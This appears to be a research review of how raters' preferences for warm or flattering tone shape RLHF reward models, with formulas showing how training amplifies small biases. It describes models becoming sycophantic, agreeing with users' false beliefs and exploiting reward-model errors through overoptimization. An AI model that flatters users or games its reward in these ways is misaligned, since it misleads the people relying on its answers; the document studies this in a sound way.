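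Later work suggests that the effect depends on the setting and can reduce trust. Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved their impressions of the computer and its performance, but only among women and only when the computer used text and a cartoon character instead of synthetic speech. Flattery also made people more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. A developer who looked only at the ratings would miss this loss of trust.

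Fogg and Nass had to program their computer to flatter people, but current chatbots often take the user's side without being told to. Cheng and colleagues found that when people asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

A computer's behaviour can also affect how hard people work for it. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, also by Fogg and Nass (1997), reports that people gave more help to a computer that had previously helped them than to a different one, working longer and doing better work. It also reports some evidence of retaliation, so people might put less effort into helping a computer that had been unhelpful.

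People still don't treat computers exactly as they treat each other. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a text conversation with a computer program, and those who believed it was a person did more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. People do seem to be polite to computers, though less than to each other, and this may have changed since the 1990s, when few people had ever talked with a machine.

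### From robot teachers to chatbot raters

Two findings plausibly apply to people who rate language models. People respond socially to machines, even when they know the machine's praise is empty. And a machine's manner can change the input people give it while its performance stays the same, as the dance experiment showed. But none of these studies tested whether an expressive language model gets higher ratings for the same content, so applying the findings to language models is reasoning by analogy.

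The analogy is weakest where it treats demonstrations as ratings. Someone who demonstrates a dance more carefully for an expressive robot gives it better information, but a rater who scores an expressive answer higher than its content deserves gives the reward model worse information. Leyzberg and colleagues' participants did not score the robot's dancing, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's remarks would have made them overrate its dancing.

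Unlike paid raters comparing answers, teachers also see the robot react to each lesson and can try again. Chatbot users are closer to teachers because they talk to the model directly and may want to encourage it. But they rarely see the model improve from their feedback, because the developer usually trains on it later.

Expressiveness can also be informative. When LightHead remarked that an animal looked interesting, people learned where the robot's knowledge was weakest, and they were right to take that into account. Unlike a cheerful "great question," a well-placed hedge from a chatbot can help its user in the same way.

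Novelty may have strengthened the effects in the robot experiments, so any effect on experienced raters may be weaker. Most participants spent a single session with an unfamiliar machine, and Nao's emotions mainly made it seem more novel. Someone who compares hundreds of answers a week may stop noticing an enthusiastic tone, although it could also influence them more if they are tired and reading quickly.

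The robot studies suggest that manner may change how often people give feedback, an effect that is easy to miss in ratings. Suppose 30% of users find an answer helpful, whether its tone is flat or warm. If 1% of those satisfied users tap a heart after the flat version and 2% after the warm one, the flat answer gets hearts from 0.3% of all users and the warm one from 0.6%. A reward model that treats every missing heart as a zero, like the one Meta trained, would predict that the warm answer is twice as likely to get a heart, although both answers helped the same number of people. Paid comparisons avoid this problem because raters have to judge every pair they receive.

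A large effect on the scores themselves seems less likely, because Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone did not significantly change quality ratings. But participants in that test read only one prepared reply, so they had little chance to form the kind of relationship a teacher has with a robot.

A closer test would use the dance experiment's design. Researchers could script a chatbot's answers, including its mistakes, and have it respond to users' corrections with fitting emotion, unfitting emotion or none. Participants would rate the answers either in the chat or in a separate program, and people who hadn't taken part in the conversation would rate the same answers. The researchers could measure how much the chatbot's manner changed the scores, how often people gave feedback and how many mistakes they caught.

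## When is a preference for a certain tone an error?

On one view, tone is part of an answer's quality, just as a doctor's manner is part of good care, so a rater who picks the kinder of two answers is telling the developer something true about what people want. On another view, a rating is a measurement, usually of an answer's accuracy or usefulness, and any effect of tone on the score is an error.

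People ask for a certain tone when they have the chance. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) found tone-related keywords in 25.5% of the statements that PRISM participants wrote in their opening survey, but in only 3.6% of the reasons HelpSteer2 raters gave for their choices. The HelpSteer2 raters had instructions to judge substance, so the gap may reflect the two tasks more than the people. Still, a quarter of PRISM participants brought up tone unprompted, which makes it hard to argue that tone is irrelevant to quality.

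### A condolence and a wrong dose

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their mother died last week and they can't sleep. Two answers both explain that grief often disturbs sleep and that a doctor can help if the sleeplessness goes on. One is gentle and the other reads like a leaflet. A rater who prefers the gentle one has made no mistake, because comfort is much of what the person needs.

Research on bereavement supports this. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice and attempts to minimize their feelings as generally unhelpful, and expressions of care and willingness to listen as helpful. In *What is good grief support?*, researchers asked people who had been through a traumatic loss what social support meant to them. Of those who answered, 64% mentioned emotional support, while informational support came up once. One person wanted people around "who don't try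 to fix you or hurry you". The participants were describing support from other people and may want something different from a chatbot.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. One answer firmly states a dangerous dose, and the other gives the right dose with some hedging. A rater who picks the firm answer is wrong, even if the preference is sincere.

Raters sometimes accept bad medical advice, but not always because of its tone. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people medical questions with answers from either doctors or a language model. Four physicians had checked the model's answers for accuracy. Participants who didn't know the source rated the model's less accurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow them. The model is outdated,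 but people without medical training may find bad advice just as hard to spot today. The answers didn't differ significantly in length or in how positive they sounded, and the researchers didn't measure confidence, so the study provides no evidence that tone made people trust the less accurate answers.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026) did look at tone in *But it sounded confident*, where 115 people judged 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, but between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that a given piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. Whether the chatbot's wording was confident or tentative made little difference, partly because participants tended to find the chatbot confident either way. The study did not cover every combination of accuracy and tone, and no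 clinician checked which advice was accurate, so its results don't rule out an effect of tone.

If a rater votes for a response that gives the wrong dose, that does not show that tone misled them, because they may not know the right dose.

The two cases also overlap. A warm reply to the grieving person might include "there was nothing you could have done", which is comforting but is also a factual claim that may be false.

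### What is the rater there to do?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they want. A preference for a certain tone can be an error in one role but not in another.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who can't judge every answer themselves. The right choice is the one the designers would have made, and they can overrule a rater who chooses differently. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected raters partly for agreeing with them. If the designers want a plain, neutral assistant, a rater who rewards exclamation marks is making an error, even if most of the public would do the same.

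Under the evidence model, raters tell developers something they don't already know. If that is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, developers should look for raters with relevant expertise. A rater who prefers an answer with the wrong dose because it sounds authoritative is giving bad evidence. But raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a condolence message cold. In that case, developers need the raters' reactions to tone, and the raters should be representative of that community.

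Under the authority model, raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". On this view, a vote for a warmer chatbot is no more mistaken than a vote for a park over a car park. Raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. A few dozen contractors who passed a screening test don't qualify. Even a representative group's vote can't change facts, such as whether a dose is dangerous.

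Coyne assigns questions about medication doses to the evidence model, but leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly to the designers, on the grounds that it has no objectively correct answer and companies have a right to decide how their own products speak. Raters can still provide evidence about what customers like. Property rights are a better basis for deciding who may choose a tone than for deciding which tone is good. A bereaved user may have good reason to complain about a brisk chatbot even if the company was entitled to build it.

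Problems arise when one rating has to serve several of these purposes. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters can't tell from this instruction whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or community standards. The resulting data may mix all three.

Coyne's main advice is to split annotation by dimension, with different raters, instructions and checks for each. Pharmacists could judge the dose, for example, while the designers or a sample of users judge the manner. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh kindness against accuracy. Coyne replies that a single overall rating already contains such a trade-off, and that the split would at least make it explicit.

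Warmth is easier to rate separately from content than confidence is, because confidence is partly a matter of content. The pharmacist, rather than a style rater, would have to decide whether the wording is as certain as the evidence allows. Someone would also have to check comforting statements for accuracy.

### Is there a preference to report?

All this assumes that raters have a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't reflect one. It distinguishes genuine preferences from non-attitudes, which people give only because someone asked; constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out; and artifacts of a misread task.

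Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters' consistency to distinguish genuine preferences from errors. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or compare ratings of different items that involve the same value. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar ratings each time.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant's scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Some of these differences may be more reasonable than they look, because participants scored answers side by side and the competing answers may have been different each time.

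In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To measure inconsistency across the dataset, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

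$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across all prompts, so a ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme alike. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

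The 13-point figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract describes it as a shift caused by filtering. If the groups rated equally many prompts, dropping one group would move the overall average by about half as much. It is also unclear whether the consistent raters were the better ones. A careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones will give more varied scores within that theme, and so have a higher ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

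Their data on harm ratings and repeated items bear only indirectly on tone, but they do show that wording can change a judgement that ought to depend on meaning. However, a consistency check can miss a tone bias altogether. The researchers acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will look perfectly consistent. Someone who always believes the more confident answer will look equally consistent.

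Testing whether scores change when an item is reworded can also make a legitimate preference look like bias. Two versions of a dangerous request should get the same harm score because only their meaning matters, but wording is part of what a rater judges in a condolence, so two condolences with the same meaning may deserve different scores.

### Could strain change what raters reward?

A preference for warmth might also depend on how the rater is feeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to favour intense emotional validation, meaning answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the person without conditions, mirror their emotions and delay practical suggestions. They draw on research suggesting that people use their own feelings as information when they evaluate things, and that distress makes them seek closeness and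 safety.

No data yet confirm the hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and how often preference raters work under similar conditions is unknown. To illustrate the possible size of the effect, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that strained raters make a fifth of the judgements and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An even split would then become 53 to 47, a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.12, or about a quarter of the gap in the tablet example.

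The most direct of the five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters could check this. The other predictions concern finished models. For example, intense validation should appear mainly in replies to people in distress and rarely in replies to neutral questions. Models affected by the bias should also be more likely to offer support, and less likely to give a stock refusal, when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. Finding these patterns would not show that strained raters were the cause, because a company could also produce them on purpose or through the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

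Even if the hypothesis is right, the strained raters are not necessarily wrong. Someone who is upset may understand better than a rested colleague what another upset person wants to hear. The shift would show that ratings depend on something besides the answers, but the developer would still have to work out which ratings to trust.

### A test for tone errors

One way to decide whether a tone preference is an error is to ask whether the rater would keep the choice after learning the facts and seeing both answers in the same tone. Learning the facts shows whether the choice was a mistake, and matching the tone shows whether tone was responsible.

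Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer that states the wrong dose firmly to one that hedges but gives the right dose. A second group of 100 sees both doses stated equally firmly, and 50 choose the wrong one. A third group of 100 sees the same equally firm answers but is told the correct dose, and only 2 choose the wrong one. Nearly all of the original 70 votes were mistakes, but tone accounts for only about 20 of them. Most of the rest came from not knowing the dose, and rewriting the answers in a neutral tone would not fix those.

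People asked twice may stick to their first choice to seem consistent, and using separate groups avoids this problem. However, the developer then learns how many votes were errors but not which ones. Asking raters beforehand what they value is no substitute, since Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants' stated priorities were weak predictors of which features of a text they rewarded.

There is good evidence that learning the facts can change ratings. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a chatbot to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Average satisfaction with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. Satisfaction with one trained on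 feedback that took simulated outcomes into account barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. But training on immediate feedback had encouraged false claims about the products, so the drop probably reflects false content more than tone.

The evidence for matching the tone of two answers comes from Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants thought an answer less likely to be correct when the model merely said it was less sure. If raters judge accuracy the same way, giving both answers the same stated confidence should change some of their choices.

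The full test doesn't apply to cases like the condolence. If both messages were equally gentle, the rater would have no reason to prefer either, but that only confirms that the rater chose based on gentleness. When a developer wants to know which message is kinder, the rater only needs to keep the choice after learning the facts. This check is still useful for a claim like "there was nothing you could have done". A rater who learns that the claim is untrue may change their mind, or may still prefer a kind falsehood to a painful truth. In the second case, the disagreement is about honesty, and the developer needs a policy on it.

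Some people will also knowingly choose flattery. Fogg and Nass's participants thought more highly of a computer that praised them even when they knew the praise was meaningless. A rater who knows that an answer is flattering and what it leaves out, but still prefers it, has not made a factual mistake. A developer can reasonably exclude that vote from training because flattery may be bad for users, but the developer is then deciding how the model should behave rather than correcting an error.

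## How does a small preference for tone grow during training?

If raters choose warm answers slightly more often than cold ones, the reward model learns to score warm answers slightly higher, and the language model learns to write more warmly. This happens whether or not the raters' preference is an error. The preferences in existing data are mostly small, but a tuned model doesn't simply produce each tone as often as raters chose it. Training pushes the model towards the answers that score highest, and when two answers are otherwise equal, a slight advantage in tone can determine which one scores higher.

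### A reward with two parts

A simple way to model the reward is to split it into content and tone:

$$r(y) = q(y) + w\,t(y)$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $q(y)$ is how much raters value its content, and $t(y)$ is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one. The tone weight, $w$, is the number of extra points a warm answer earns.

Suppose raters compare two answers with equally good content and choose the warm one 55% of the time. The content terms cancel, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the tone weight as the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

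$$w = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

This is less than half the gap of 0.49 in the tablet example, where 62 of 100 raters chose the warm answer.

Raters' tone weights will differ, but averaging over many raters removes most of the individual differences, as it did with the tablet votes, and leaves the 0.20 they share. A reward model fitted to everyone's votes will therefore learn a tone weight close to 0.20.

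Even the individual differences may average out only slowly as raters are added. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that raters with the same employer, region and workload may make similar errors. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their votes provide only about as much information as 48 independent votes. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. It would make a developer's estimate of the average tilt less precise, but would not change the tilt itself.

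### From 55% of votes to 93% of answers

The next step is to tune the language model. In the standard version, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model that training starts from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, so a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty. (Many papers use β for the penalty itself, which is $1/\beta$ here.)

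The model that maximizes this expression has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Ideal training therefore only reweights answers the base model could already give. An extra 0.20 points of reward multiplies the odds of a warm answer by $e^{0.20\beta}$. This is the same as raising the raters' odds, 0.55/0.45, to the power $\beta$.

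Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are warm and their content is as good as that of the cold ones. The odds of a warm answer start at 1 to 4. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies them by 1.22 and the share of warm answers rises to 23%. At $\beta = 10$, it multiplies them by 7.4 and the share reaches 65%. At $\beta = 20$, the factor is 55 and the share is 93%. The result is very sensitive to the size of the original preference:

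| Raters who choose the warm answer | Warm answers at β = 1 | Warm answers at β = 10 | Warm answers at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 22% | 45% | 73% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 62% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, training doesn't exaggerate the raters' preference. A base model that gave warm and cold answers equally often would end up giving warm ones 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters choose them. But Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the ideal model at $\beta = 10$ gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

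With no penalty, a model that maximizes reward alone will always give whichever of two answers most raters prefer, even if they split 51 to 49, as in an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). A better reward model would not prevent this, because the rewards in the example already match the raters' preferences perfectly.

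Slocum and colleagues also give an example of this loss of variety. When they asked a model tuned with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it often gave the doctor the same name, though few raters can have had strong preferences about the name.

Amplification can also help when raters disagree because of random error, as Slocum and colleagues note. If 70% of raters recognize a correct answer and the other 30% make a mistake, the model should be right more than 70% of the time. But the same calculation also turns raters' slight preference for warmth into a model that sounds warm almost all the time.

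### When does tone beat accuracy?

Suppose a cold, correct answer competes with a warm, wrong one. If raters pick the correct answer 70% of the time when the tone is the same, correctness is worth $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ points. After subtracting the 0.20 points for warmth, the cold answer leads by $0.85 - 0.20 = 0.65$ points, and raters choose it in about 66% of comparisons.

On a harder question, raters might spot the correct answer only 52% of the time. Correctness is then worth 0.08 points, so the warm, wrong answer leads by 0.12 and wins about 53% of comparisons. The two answers would tie if raters spotted the correct one 55% of the time, as often as they choose warmth. A weak preference for tone therefore matters most on questions that raters can barely judge.

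Optimization widens both leads. If the base model gives only these two answers, and gives them equally often, then at $\beta = 10$ the tuned model gives the warm, wrong answer about 77% of the time on the hard question, but only about 0.2% of the time on the easier one.

Usually, though, a model can give an answer that is both warm and correct, and be rewarded for both. If warmth and accuracy are unrelated in the base model's answers, a preference for warmth makes the model warmer without making it less accurate. The preference reduces accuracy when warm answers are more often wrong.

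Suppose the base model is right 70% of the time, but the 20% of its answers that are warm are right only 40% of the time. If raters pick the correct answer over an incorrect one 52% of the time, ideal training at $\beta = 10$ raises accuracy to 72%. Without the preference for warmth, accuracy would have risen to 84%. A developer who compared the model before and after training would see a 2-point gain and could easily miss the 12 points lost to the preference. If raters picked correct answers no more often than chance, the preference would lower accuracy to 53%.

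### Which behaviours does training amplify?

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that covers these examples. Let $g(y)$ measure any feature of an answer, such as whether it is warm or wrong. For the ideal tuned model, the average of $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$, which grows very quickly with reward. Training therefore amplifies whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers, even if raters never wanted it. In the last example, nobody rewarded mistakes, but they tended to appear in warm answers, which scored higher.

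For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the base model's answers that have the feature, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. In the example with equal content and $\beta = 10$, $p$ is 0.2, $m_1$ is 7.4, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.3. The change is 0.45, a rise from 20% to 65%.

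The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base model nearly always answers the same way. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, will hardly become more sycophantic. This holds when $\beta$ is moderate, but a large $\beta$ can still make a rare behaviour common. If 1% of the base model's answers were warm, the share would reach 7% at $\beta = 10$ and 36% at $\beta = 20$.

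Under weak optimisation pressure, a behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than the answers that don't, and less common if their average is lower. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the raters' average log-odds preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, across pairs in which only one answer does.

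Warm answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than cold ones. Suppose nine in ten warm answers are mildly warm and beat a cold answer 55% of the time, while the tenth gushes and wins only 10% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20 for the mild answers and −2.20 for the gushing one, so warm answers score 0.04 points less than cold ones on average, and very weak training pressure would make the model slightly colder.

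Strong pressure would have the opposite effect. At $\beta = 10$, the gushing answers almost disappear, while the mildly warm ones grow from 18% to 63% of the total. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reversals are possible because the effect of strong pressure depends on the highest-scoring answers rather than the average. Training could therefore remove the flattery that raters find excessive and still make milder warmth the norm.

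These theorems hold for any feature, including warmth. However, Shapira and colleagues wrote about agreement with users' false beliefs and tested only that. Extending their conclusions to tone is an inference, and it holds only where a reward model gives warm answers higher scores.

### Picking the best of several drafts

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model at all. In best-of-N selection, the model drafts N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the average of a feature by

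$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking have much influence.

If all the drafts have equally good content, a warm one is chosen whenever the set contains one. If 20% of drafts are warm, the user gets a warm answer 59% of the time with 4 drafts and 97% of the time with 16. This holds whether raters chose warmth 55% or 95% of the time, because any positive weight on tone breaks the tie.

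Tone matters much less when the drafts differ in quality. Suppose the value of their content follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and warmth is still worth 0.20 points. With 16 drafts, about 26% of the winners are warm, and with 1,000 drafts, only about 32% are. Selection mostly favors better content, and tone decides the winner only when the top drafts have content of similar value.

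A similar limit applies to training. Under the same bell curve, the ideal model at $\beta = 10$ would still give warm answers 65% of the time, but its content would also have to improve by ten standard deviations, which is unrealistic. Figures like 65% and 93% are most plausible where the content hardly varies, for example in how a model opens a reply or phrases a simple fact, and much less plausible for difficult questions.

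### Tests on agreement and formatting

Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on factual questions in which a user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

The accurate answers had the higher average reward for most prompts, but the agreeing answers had it for roughly 30% to 40%, a large enough share to matter. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

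The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to drafts from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because only the strength of selection changed. The same model also became more sycophantic after tuning with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show why.

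The agreeing and accurate answers also differed in tone. In one example, a user suggests that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. The agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right", while the accurate one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No." Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored answers higher partly for an encouraging or assertive style, and they did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. Tone could therefore account for some of their 30% to 40%, but the experiment can't show how much.

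*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controlled experiment on formatting. The researchers removed answers containing lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

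Zhang and colleagues then used such reward models to tune language models. DPO made both kinds of formatting more common, even with the reward model trained without deliberately biased pairs. PPO and an online form of DPO, in which the language model keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, amplified the bias more than ordinary DPO did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, online DPO produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and further rounds increased it.

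The formula for the ideal model suggests why repeated rounds can have this effect. If each round starts from the previous round's model, uses the same reward and measures drift only from that starting point, the pressures add up. Five rounds at $\beta = 2$ then give the same result as one round at $\beta = 10$, although each round looks cautious on its own.

Tone may not spread as easily as lists do. Lists are easy to detect, and the added pairs always favoured them, whereas raters favour warmth only somewhat more than half the time. Reward models also differ in how they score features closer to tone. Zhang and colleagues gave seven preference models pairs of answers that were identical except for exclamation marks. The version with exclamation marks won 80.5% of the time with one model and 28.5% with another. Win rates for an affirmative tone ranged from 21% to 88.75%. The same training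 method could therefore make a language model more or less effusive, depending on which of these models supplied the reward.

Human preferences for formatting don't always lead to a visible change either. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements. After DPO, the larger model used markdown in about 57% of its answers, compared with 56% before, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate test on held-out data still showed that the training had introduced a formatting bias. Counting how often a behaviour appears can therefore miss a learned preference that rarely affects the model's answers.

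### What the ideal model leaves out

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited data and that training reaches the best possible solution. In practice, data and computing power are limited, and developers often stop training early. A language model may also lack the capacity to change its tone without changing other things.

Real tone weights also vary by topic. Warmth may raise a reward model's score for a condolence but have no effect on its score for a piece of code, and the PRISM ratings suggest that how much people like positive sentiment varies from one conversation to the next. A single average weight would understate the effect in some conversations and overstate it in others.

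Developers dilute the preference when they combine the reward that favours warmth with others that don't depend on tone. If that reward makes up a tenth of the total, the effective tone weight falls from 0.20 to 0.02. At $\beta = 10$, the share of warm answers would then rise from 20% to only 23%, instead of 65%. But if a developer adds another signal that favours warmth, such as thumbs-up clicks, the tone weights of the two signals add together.

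### When more reward makes answers worse

We have assumed so far that the reward accurately reflects raters' preferences. Actual reward models also make mistakes, and a language model trained hard to maximize the reward will drift towards answers that those mistakes score too highly. Beyond some point, its scores keep rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward overoptimization.

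Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used one large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimized a language model against a smaller one, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the formula

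$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of optimization and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues use the length of answers to illustrate several ways a reward can go wrong, and the same reasoning applies to tone. If the more capable models in a dataset are also friendlier, a reward model could learn to reward friendliness even if raters ignored tone completely and chose the more accurate answers. Optimizing that reward would make answers friendlier without making them more accurate. A positive tone weight in a reward model therefore doesn't prove that tone swayed the raters.

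A reward model can also extend a pattern too far. If raters usually preferred answers with a kind sentence to answers without one, the reward model might give even higher scores to an answer with five kind sentences, although raters had never seen such an answer and would have disliked it.

The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Warmth may be another such feature, but the paper does not report testing it.

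More data helps with a reward model's own mistakes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much a model can gain from a given number of comparisons, $M$, and a given limit on its KL divergence, $K$. They found that the gain grows roughly in line with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. If $K$ is too small, the developer misses possible improvements, and if it is too large, the model starts to exploit errors in the reward. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that the researchers tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

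The pattern held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. But that noise did not favour any particular kind of answer, and the researchers measured success with the same 70-billion-parameter reward model that had supplied the preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their experiments, which don't capture cases where the labels differ from what people really want. If a gold-standard model preferred warmth, warmer answers would count as better, and the bias would not show up in the scores.

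A developer who collects more comparisons can optimize harder before the reward model's own mistakes become a serious problem, but the extra optimization will also amplify any preference for warmth that the raters share.

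## What has happened to the tone of trained models?

The calculations above show how a slight preference for warm answers could come to dominate a model's style. It is harder to establish whether this has happened to real models, because a chatbot's tone can have many causes. To attribute a change to raters, we would want evidence that they favoured the tone, that a reward model learned this preference from them, and that training on the reward changed the chatbot. Most studies test one of these steps at a time. The best evidence about a whole system comes from OpenAI, which withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 and partly blamed users' feedback.

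### Models that favour flattery more than people do

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same pairs of edited answers and compared their choices. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For sycophancy, they used 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it more agreeable, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. The judges compared these two rewritten versions, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when editing would be in both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

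People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. An 80% preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39 points, almost three times the gap in the tablet example. With only about 100 pairs, the figure for people could easily be off by ten points, but it would still be lower than the models' figures.

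Developers increasingly use models like these in place of human judges. A chatbot trained on the models' choices could become sycophantic even if people who saw the same answers had no preference for flattery. Human raters may still be partly responsible, because the model judges are themselves chatbots and may have learned the preference from earlier human feedback. The experiment can't show where they learned it, but it does show that developers who find a sycophantic bias in preference data should check whether people or models supplied the labels.

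The result also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the edited answers were both friendlier and more agreeable. GPT-4o had been instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. One of the paper's examples, an answer about exercise, contains the phrases "You're absolutely right to ask" and "insightful question". A judge could have chosen such an answer for the praise, the agreement or both.

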